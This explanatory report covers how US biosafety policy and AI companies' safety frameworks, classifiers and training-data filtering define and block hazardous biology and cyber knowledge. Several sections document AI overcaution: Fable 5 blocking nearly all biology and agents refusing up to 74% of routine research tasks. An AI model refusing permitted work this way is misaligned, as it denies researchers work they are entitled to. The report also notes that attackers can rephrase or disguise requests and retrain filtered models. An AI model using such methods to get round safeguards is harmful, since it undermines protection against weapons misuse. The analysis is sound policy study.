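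The policy sets a single standard, but many researchers deny that it is clear. The American Society for Microbiology supports strong oversight but objects that the definitions are broad, the penalties high, and the line between prohibited and potential research ambiguous (ASM, 2026). Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on work that helps to detect and treat disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asks what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members.

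These critics speak for people who do or depend on the research. Lipsitch's criticism is harder to discount because he has long wanted tighter controls on risky pathogen work. He warns in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, goes further and thinks the drafters meant to chill infectious disease research in general.

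Whatever its drafters intended, the policy could lead cautious scientists to flag many projects or quietly choose other subjects. An investigator who wrongly attests that a project is safe risks losing federal funding for five years, while flagging a harmless project delays it by some months for review. Imperiale gives the example of researchers who make bacteria resistant to an antibiotic so that they can look for drugs that work differently. Drug resistance is one of the policy's seven outcomes, so these researchers would have to rely on reviewers to judge the consequences small.

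Early experience gives the critics some support. NIH began pausing projects in 2025 under an executive order that used a similar definition. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, puts the number of paused projects at 40, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the government set up the review body and issued guidance. The policy allowed 90 days to set up the body and 120 to issue guidance to institutions, which put the deadlines in October and November 2026.

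The tuberculosis work is paused while officials sort out the rules, and reviewers may well allow most of it to resume. Any definition wide enough to cover an unknown virus will also cover a good deal of ordinary microbiology, so the government needs reviewers who can clear the ordinary work quickly. The central body must report publicly each year on its recommendations. Over time, those reports could show investigators how it interprets words such as "substantial" and "significant", but the first applicants will have to guess.

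## How AI companies turn risk thresholds into blocked topics

An AI company defines hazardous knowledge twice, first in its frontier safety framework and then for its safety classifiers. The framework describes how capable a model must be to count as dangerous, based on whom it could help and how much harm those people could do. The classifiers' definition determines the answer a user gets, and it can be much broader. Anthropic's framework concerns weapons that could cause a catastrophe, yet in the autumn of 2026 a toxicologist who asked Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models, a work question would often have received the answer from a weaker model.

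### Whom a dangerous model would help

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, a model reaches the threshold for "non-novel" weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it. The weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

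A model reaches the threshold for novel weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to design, test and spread a new agent, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. "Otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the "small number" of specialists means something like hundreds. The weapon must be capable of consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic rewrote this threshold in May 2026 to match more closely the threat it had in mind.

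OpenAI first decides which risks deserve a threshold at all. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk closely only if it meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could mean thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
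- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using tools from about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to head it off.

Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet these criteria. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a lower group that it is still researching. Its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, partly because of legal controls on information. These controls therefore make it harder for an AI company to find out whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

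OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, for each risk it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat. The help must go beyond what the novice could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the deadliest and most transmissible agents on the US government's lists. It is also Critical if it could make a regulated or novel biological threat with no human help once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and it must stop developing a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

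Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The framework has one critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if, in Google's attack scenarios, it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google has also added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Other critical levels cover cyberattacks, manipulation and the automation of AI research.

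| Threshold | Who gets help | Compared with | Size of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background | Not stated | "Catastrophic", no figure |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, High | A novice | Tools available in 2021 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
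| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Not stated separately | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Google, critical level | "Low to medium resourced" actors | A world without generative AI | "Severe", no figure |

OpenAI and Anthropic could rate the same model differently. Suppose a model made a world-leading specialist far more productive but couldn't bring a team of recent graduates up to her level. OpenAI might rate it Critical because it enables an expert, but it might not meet Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which requires a model that can replace an expert.

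The baselines date from 2021 or 2023 because, if each company compared its new model with its rivals' latest releases, every model might add only a little and none would ever cross a threshold. However, using older baselines also means counting help that anyone can now get elsewhere. Google can account for this later, when it decides whether the risk from a release is acceptable, by considering that other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards.

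All of these thresholds leave the amount of help vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that the High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or all of them. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" has the same problem. A model that raised a novice's chance of success from one in a million to one in a thousand would help a great deal in relative terms, but almost every novice would still fail.

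### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, to meet legal requirements such as California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to OpenAI (2026), it builds on the company's older *Preparedness Framework* and applies parts of it. The newer framework has four risk categories: cyber offense, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), harmful manipulation and loss of control.

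OpenAI lowered its definition of severe harm from thousands of casualties to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. A model counts as a systemic risk if it could materially contribute to harm on that scale. But the upper two of the three new CBRN tiers repeat the earlier High and Critical definitions almost word for word, so the capabilities a model needs to reach them haven't changed. This suggests that the casualty figures don't have much influence on where the thresholds fall.

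The examples attached to the tiers are more useful. A tier 1 model might collect public information, find the relevant papers and even give step-by-step procedures with specific parameters. A tier 2 model troubleshoots successfully and gives help similar to a specialist's, which a non-specialist would struggle to find online. This help is close to mentoring in general laboratory skill, which export law mostly leaves uncontrolled. OpenAI treats this skill as the main thing a novice lacks.

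The other categories are less settled. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

### Deciding that a model has crossed

A company has to decide whether a model meets one of these definitions, and its tests usually don't give a clear answer. OpenAI says some tests can show that a model hasn't reached a new threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. The company has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next round of tests. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

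OpenAI had to make such a decision in August 2026 about Astra, an unreleased model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and continued the rest under closer monitoring. On a strict reading, a Critical model calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so OpenAI either thought its new controls were adequate or distinguished reaching a threshold from being unable to rule it out.

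A user can't tell from any of this which questions she may ask. The biological thresholds don't name any subject narrower than biology or chemistry, and they describe what a model could help a hypothetical attacker do. Once a model crosses a threshold, the company still has to decide which of millions of requests to block, when almost all of them come from harmless people.

### How a written constitution becomes a filter

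A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, but someone who wants a weapon will ignore it. Companies enforce the policy partly with safety classifiers. Anthropic plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its original "Constitutional Classifiers" on models past its non-novel threshold, with exemptions for trusted users.

Constitutional classifiers are named after the classifier constitution, the written description of restricted and allowed content. (This is separate from Anthropic's public constitution, which describes Claude's character and values.) *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, explains in detail how such a document becomes a filter. It describes an open classifier based on the method that Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025.

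The team first divided content into 46 policies, 29 for harmful content and 17 for harmless content, and then into 2,940 subcategories. A language model generated example requests for the subcategories. The team modelled the style of these examples on real text, because requests a model makes up freely tend to be cleaner and more uniform than what people type.

For every harmful subcategory, the team also generated harmless requests on the same topic, using much of the same vocabulary. A request for a way to poison someone undetected might be paired with a nurse's question about how to recognise poisoning. Without such pairs, a classifier can learn to block any sentence containing "poison". The team also added everyday harmless requests, disguised versions of harmful ones, and translations. Both harmful and harmless examples appear in all 46 languages, so that the classifier doesn't learn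 to treat a language as a sign of danger.

The team used the resulting set of about 1.26 million labelled examples to train two fairly small models that read a request and predict whether it is safe and which part of the constitution it falls under. The constitution affects the classifier only through these examples. A lawyer can check whether export law covers a technique by comparing the technique with the text of the regulation, but a classifier applies a pattern it learned from examples, so it can get a request wrong even when the constitution is clear about it.

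Anthropic followed similar steps when it narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in the summer of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data from the revised text and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research.

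### What happens to a request

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that classifiers check every request to Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1. They also check everything else the model reads, including uploaded files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Text the user didn't write can therefore trigger a block.

If the classifiers find nothing, Fable answers. If they flag the request, the system normally sends it to a weaker model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Requests about biology, chemistry and the life sciences go to Opus 5, and those about attacking computer systems go to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the flagged request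 is still in the conversation and can set off the classifiers again.

A classifier can also stop Fable partway through an answer. Anthropic described this design in 2024. It planned classifiers that would update their score as the model wrote, so they could catch a harmful answer without making the user wait for the whole text. Slower classifiers would look for threats afterwards.

If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model. Software developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API get no fallback unless they set one up. Opus has its own safeguards and blocks some of the requests switched to it. Anthropic charges for a biology request even if the classifier blocks it before Fable starts responding, arguing that this makes organised attempts to probe the safeguards more expensive.

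Fallbacks apply in four areas:

- much of what Anthropic considers dual-use biology, such as virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design
- offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware or tools that exploit software flaws
- "distillation attacks", including attempts to extract summaries of the model's reasoning
- a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models, such as designing AI chips

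Anthropic says the safeguards exist because of the danger of large cyberattacks and bioweapons, but that explains only the first half of this list. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a threshold for automated research, which corresponds to the entry on help with AI development. Distillation usually means training another model on a model's outputs. Blocking it keeps others from copying the capability without the safeguards, and it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. A private company's list of restricted knowledge can mix public safety with the company's own interests, and users have no easy way to tell which explains an entry.

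### Why the filter is wider than the threshold

Anthropic divides biology requests into four kinds: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless but close to dual-use, and clearly harmless. It blocks the third kind too, as a safety margin. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it set that margin so wide that the classifier blocked almost all biology. The August update narrowed it, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Questions about lab results, symptoms and basic biology now mostly go through, but the classifier still blocks dual-use research and the requests that remain in the margin.

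Anthropic blocks the dual-use work because it can rarely tell a good purpose from a bad one by reading a request. Someone developing a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to protect against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research isolating the parts of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A skilled attacker can describe his project in the same terms these researchers would use. A classifier's training data includes harmless requests paired with harmful ones, but these are of little use because the wording or context of each pair reveals the intent, and a careful attacker would leave those clues out.

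The threshold for novel weapons probably widens the filter further. For models past it, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* calls for the same protections over "an expanded set of potential use cases". A filter against known weapons could concentrate on known agents and the steps for making them. But a company can't list weapons that nobody has designed yet, so it has to restrict the skills needed to design them. One of those skills is molecular design, which chemists also use to look for new medicines.

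Export law exempts general techniques and most published information. Anthropic's account of its classifier includes no exemption for published facts, and the classifier treats some general techniques as hazardous. This makes sense if the danger comes from a patient expert who can apply the literature to a particular problem, rather than from any single fact. But this approach also restricts whole fields of ordinary science.

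Anthropic argues that wrongly blocking a biologist makes an answer somewhat worse, while wrongly helping an attacker might cause a catastrophe. Judge Warren compared errors in the same way in the *Progressive* case, and the same objection applies. Anthropic has better arguments than he did, though. It was deciding how to release a model that it could have withheld, and it estimates that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. The fallback to Opus 5 also reduces the harm from each wrongly blocked question. A pupil who asked about cell division in the first weeks would have lost very little, because Opus 5 can explain it well.

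The fallback also shows that Anthropic is classifying how much a model can help, rather than the knowledge itself. The same question can be too dangerous for Fable 5 but acceptable for Opus 5, even though the facts are identical, because the stronger model could help someone who already has those facts get further. That fits the threshold, which is about uplift, but it is hard on researchers with the most difficult problems, because they are the ones who would notice the difference between the two models.

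### The virologist asks Claude

Anthropic's thresholds concern how much a model could help people make weapons, including people with only a basic technical background. Anthropic found that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help that was unavailable elsewhere, and this finding led to a filter. The filter also applies to the virologist who wants to study how bird flu comes to infect mammals, even though she has far more technical training and isn't trying to make a weapon.

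Suppose she starts with the mildest version of her study and asks Fable 5 how to compare the genes of viruses from infected birds and mammals. The classifier may well flag the request because it is professional virology. If it does, she would see a notice and Opus 5 would help her instead, perhaps quite well.

If a user asks how to alter the bird flu virus so that it spreads more easily between mammals, Fable will almost certainly not answer, and Opus's own safeguards might also block the request. Fable will probably answer a question about bird flu symptoms in people, although it probably wouldn't have when Anthropic first released it. If the user uploads a draft paper on transmission and asks only for help with the grammar, its contents could still trigger a fallback.

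The company's filter therefore catches the gene comparison, which both sets of government rules would probably allow. But its penalty is by far the lightest, since she gets a weaker answer rather than losing funding or going to prison. She can try to get past the filter legitimately by applying to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, a form of trusted access that gives life science professionals more permissive safeguards on Claude Opus, Sonnet and Mythos. Anthropic's description of the program doesn't mention Fable.

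## Knowledge left out of training data

A developer can also restrict knowledge before training a model, by removing documents from the training data. If the developer removes enough text about virology, the finished model can give little information on the subject, however cleverly someone phrases a request.

A safety classifier checks requests one at a time, and a company can retrain it in a few weeks or relax it for a verified scientist. Filtering the training data affects every user of the model, and usually happens before anyone knows what those users will ask. Reversing it means training the model further or starting again. Users are also less likely to notice filtering. The virologist sees a notice when Anthropic's classifier flags her question, but a model trained without data on her virus may just give her a poor answer, and she can't easily tell whether the developer removed the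 subject or the model is bad at it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data. None gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering had worked.

### Viruses missing from biology models

Two biology models show how broad such a removal can be. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, excluded viral proteins from its training data. Evo 2 is trained on genomes in roughly the way a language model is trained on text, and its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The exclusion did not cover viruses that infect only bacteria.

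The developers made these decisions themselves, and both exclusions are far wider than the federal list of select agents. Evo 2's exclusion covers viruses of tomato plants as well as smallpox. Such a crude category is easy to apply, and it lets developers avoid publishing a ranking of the most dangerous viruses. But it makes the model less useful to someone who studies a harmless plant virus.

The exclusions made ESM3 noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses and left Evo 2 poor at predicting how well variants of human viruses would survive and multiply. After some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, it got better at predicting the sequences of such viruses and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. A capable team with the model's weights and suitable data can therefore restore at least some of what the developers removed,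 but an ordinary user has to accept the developers' decision.

### Deleting one document in twelve

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether filtering could hold up better in a language model. They trained several fairly small models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Another language model, Llama 3.3, extracted key terms from 24,453 biology papers, and the strongest filter deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training.

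The filter's terms included "pathogen", so it must have removed a lot of ordinary biology. For the last stage of training, the team also tried a milder version in which a classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those it labeled harmless. That cut the share of documents removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%.

The filtered models scored about the same as random guessing on one test of the unwanted knowledge and did no worse on unrelated subjects. They lacked this knowledge even after the team trained them on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. Filtering still worked after 10,000 steps of this training, whereas earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, usually failed within a few hundred. The team points out that this is not much training for a determined attacker, though good data for it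 may be expensive to collect.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using material that a user supplies. When the team gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. The virologist could paste in her own papers and get sensible help, and so could an attacker who had found the right papers.

Llama drew the blocked terms only from papers that other people had selected. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a real system needs a carefully defined boundary and that they "do not confront this challenge". They used an existing benchmark as their target instead, which is reasonable for an experiment on whether filtering works. They released their code but withheld the deleted documents as a precaution, which makes it harder to check how much harmless science they removed.

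### The benchmark that supplied the definition

The papers came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, a test of about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues wanted a public measure of hazardous knowledge because AI companies kept their own tests private (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). Academics and technical consultants worked out how an attacker might use a language model, then wrote questions the attacker might need to answer. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

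Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard, with general biology at the bottom and things like a "cookbook" for smallpox at the top. They wrote their questions about the middle level, which includes expert virology and methods for rebuilding viruses from their genes. A public test on the most dangerous knowledge would itself have helped attackers, so they chose topics that lead up to that knowledge, lie close to it or form part of it.

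Before releasing the benchmark, the team asked experts to flag sensitive questions and dropped every question they flagged. Two more experts then examined each biology and chemistry question. This process removed 122 biology questions, which the team kept as a private test. The team also worked with outside lawyers to assess whether publication complied with both sets of US export controls.

Because of the legal review, WMDP should contain only material that is lawful to publish. One sample question is about which mutations kept appearing when H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Fouchier's ferret paper reported findings of this kind, and officials in two countries eventually let him publish it. In WMDP, the same sort of finding counts as knowledge an AI model might be better without. Export law and WMDP clearly measure different things, but they need not contradict each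 other, since a model can explain a paper to people who could never have followed it on their own.

Some of the choices were also judgments about what the public needs. More than a fifth of the biology questions concern viral vectors, modified viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Li and colleagues recognise the medical benefits but believe that wide public access to this information has little value and could do harm, though a patient considering gene therapy might disagree.

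As evidence that the benchmark is a good proxy, they report that two models scored about as well on the 122 private questions as on the public ones. When they edited those models to erase the knowledge, scores on both sets fell together. This suggests that the public questions track the more sensitive ones, at least in a multiple-choice test. But the erasure also affected ordinary virology knowledge. One model's score on a standard virology exam fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing, while its college biology score barely changed.

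Lee, Han and Yun (2026) use WMDP as a ready-made definition, as O'Brien and colleagues did. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, they use it to represent hazardous biology, but they object that filtering permanently destroys content with legitimate uses. They instead insert a special marker before hazardous sentences in the training text. The model learns to answer dangerous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them when it is absent. The company never adds the marker to a public user's request.

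This cut the WMDP biology score of the largest model in the main series from 79.2% to 17.9%, with a much smaller loss on other subjects. The model also refused more selectively when it retained more of the hazardous knowledge, which is a reason to doubt that ignorance is always safer. But the method depends on the company keeping control of the model, so it wouldn't protect one that anyone can download.

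Lee and colleagues also gave each sentence in the WMDP papers a hazard score and marked only those above a cut-off, about 40% of the text. The scoring is rough because it relies on two groups of keywords. WMDP uses these papers as a stand-in for more dangerous material, so a developer who removes everything resembling them will remove a lot of text that nobody has judged to be dangerous.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

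In October 2026, Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed cyberattack-related material from the training of a far more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Refusals had also proved weak in the previous version, Kimi K3. Government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

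On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5%, so the removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the earlier model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. The removal reduced the improvement over Kimi K3 by about a sixth, and the released model was still much better at exploiting software flaws.

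One possible reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts found in a small share of documents. Facts about a particular virus's mutations fit that description better than the ability to find mistakes in code.

Moonshot's standard was also relative to other models, since it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its count, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 85.7%, which the unfiltered Kimi would have beaten and the released version did not. Under this standard, the acceptable level of hacking ability rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger open model.

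Moonshot chose both the standard and the material to remove. The Chinese government may also set limits. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, citing Reuters, reported that China had proposed export controls earlier that month, including a ban on exporting technology that uses AI to generate malicious software.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues don't think developers should make such decisions alone. They propose that the government sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from it. The name is modeled on laboratory safety levels, but the two scales don't correspond.

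| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive in the environment or evade detection | Users prove their identity |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use |
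| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, do more harm or evade immunity better than natural strains | Screening in advance |

BDL-1 covers much the same kind of data that Evo 2's developers left out, but under this proposal it gets the lightest restriction. At the top two levels, scientists would run their code in a secure computing environment that holds the data, and take away only results that have passed a check. The suggested safeguards also include monitoring how users type and, for BDL-4, facial recognition.

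The scheme would apply only to newly created data, because Bloomfield and colleagues want to control datasets before they become generally available to AI developers, and genomes in public databases already are. The *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities* (2024), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, noted that access to pathogen data is hard to control because the data is widely available and useful for medicine and disease surveillance.

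Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would turn the broad levels into objective rules that specify virus families, types of data and quantities. Scientists would classify their own projects before collecting data, institutional or regional committees would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying experiments itself. The rules would also bind privately funded scientists. Bloomfield and colleagues oppose making the NIH the permanent regulator because it funds so much of the research, though they would let it write interim rules if Congress is slow.

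Suppose the virologist sequences bird flu from dead gulls and infected foxes. The sequences alone would probably be BDL-1. If she also measures how strongly each virus binds to human and animal tissue, the data would probably be at least BDL-2. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak, so her data might be exempt if bird flu were spreading widely.

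That exception addresses one open-science objection, that delays in sharing data during an outbreak can cause deaths. Bloomfield and colleagues also accept that open data speeds up discovery and lets scientists check one another's results. They reply mainly that the vast majority of biological data would stay at BDL-0. They add that a planned system would probably be better than rules officials improvise after a scare.

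Scientists also have reason to fear slow and arbitrary decisions. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and some researchers have complained that the committees block disfavoured lines of study. Bloomfield and colleagues propose guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal to an independent body. Small laboratories couldn't afford secure environments with enough computing power to train AI models, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared one that charges usage fees.

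They also argue that the controls could help open-source AI. If attackers can't get the data they need to retrain a model, its developer has less reason to keep the weights private. The argument is plausible for data from new kinds of measurement, but it doesn't apply to data that is already public.

The proposal also depends on an assumption that nobody has tested well. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the most dangerous abilities to require data on what viruses do, such as how a mutation affects transmission, and not just their genetic sequences. They concede that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will survive and multiply. If models can learn enough that way, restricting new measurements would burden virologists while existing public data gave attackers most of what they needed. The researchers say they would then have to revise the levels. They also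 say the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biology laboratories adopts similar rules.

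## How well the lists separate danger from ordinary science

A hazard list can restrict something harmless, which is a false positive, or let something dangerous through, which is a false negative. The tuberculosis projects paused under the new biology policy probably include many false positives. A bird flu strain that was mild in chickens but spread easily between people would be a false negative for the export list.

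Doctors use the same terms for medical tests, and they can often use a later, better test to confirm who was ill. AI companies rarely have such a check. If a classifier blocks a question about toxins, nobody finds out what the person would have done with the answer. Counting the errors also requires first deciding which requests are dangerous, and experts disagree about that.

### Why an accurate filter mostly stops harmless requests

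Suppose users send an AI model a million biology questions, and 100 of those come from people who would use the answer to do serious harm. A safety classifier blocks 99% of the dangerous questions and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous questions | Harmless questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked | 99 | 9,999 |
| Let through | 1 | 989,901 |

In this invented example, the classifier misses only one dangerous question, yet about 99 of every 100 questions it blocks are harmless. This is because it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless questions, and that 1% far outnumbers all the dangerous ones. If the company cut this false positive rate to 0.1%, about 91% of the blocked questions would still be harmless. Nobody knows the real share of dangerous requests, but it is presumably very small.

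A large number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is bad. This one would wrongly block about 10,000 questions per million while answering 99% of the harmless ones. It blocks about 101 harmless questions for each dangerous one, so it does more good than harm if an average dangerous answer does more than 101 times as much harm as an average wrongful block. The ratio is easily that high if the danger is a pandemic and the wrongly blocked user just gets a somewhat weaker answer. But the calculation assumes that the block prevents the harm. Many would-be attackers would fail even with the answer, and a persistent one can rephrase the question or try another company's model.

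### Fable 5's biology filter

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it warned that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said the safeguards would trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions across all subjects. In August, Anthropic explained that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. Both statements can be true if few sessions are about biology, so a low overall rate can hide how little biologists can use the product.

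The filter also caught some programmers. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable to help rewrite salmon, his widely used program for analysing RNA data, in a different programming language. The classifier immediately rejected his detailed plan and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. He had already rewritten several other programs fairly smoothly with Opus models. The task was programming, but his plan was presumably full of biological terms.

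In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) writes that the blocking became a running joke. Users reported that harmless requests set off the safeguards, sometimes stopping a session partway through a task. Even after the August update, one observer joked that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

Anthropic had expected the frustration and thought it was worth it. It said Fable could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state's scientists would be especially good at disguising a weapons project, and blocking nearly the whole subject at least doesn't depend on recognising one.

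The August rewrite cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, so for every 1,000 fallbacks the old classifier caused, the new one would cause about 150. The 850 questions that no longer trigger a fallback are probably mostly harmless, since most biology questions are, and that is a large improvement for students and patients. But the figure doesn't show how many of the remaining 150 are harmless, or whether dangerous requests now get through more often.

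Anthropic did not publish how often the new classifier misses dangerous requests, or the text of the rewritten rules. The company credits a classifier that is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Outsiders can't check how much of the 85% came from the better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

By September, Anthropic described biology as one of the categories with its lowest false positive rates, but the same help page advised against using Fable for professional biology research. These statements are compatible because Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the content is outside the classifier's intended scope, which includes much of virology. If the classifier stops the virologist from comparing bird flu genes, Anthropic may therefore record the block as correct even though she considers it a mistake.

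The November version, Fable 5.2, still has strong biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, which has the same underlying model as Fable.

### Routine research and hidden hazards

Outside researchers have tried to measure both kinds of error across several companies. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which work through a task in several steps using files and software tools. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that each concealed a hazard.

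One routine task is to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, much as antivenom researchers do. One hazard task is to explain how to produce and purify a protein described in an attached file. Nothing in the request shows that the protein is toxic, so the agent has to examine the sequence to find out.

The team tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, some of them in two harnesses (the software that lets a model act as an agent), for a total of 16 configurations. Depending on the configuration, agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazard tasks. Nearly every configuration refused routine work more often than hidden hazards. Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest on both.

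In most configurations, the provider's filter caused most of the refusals by blocking requests before the model could consider them. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, while the model itself declined only 4%. Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazard tasks (correlation 0.91). This suggests that the providers' systems differed mainly in how readily they refused biology tasks, and much less in how well they recognised danger.

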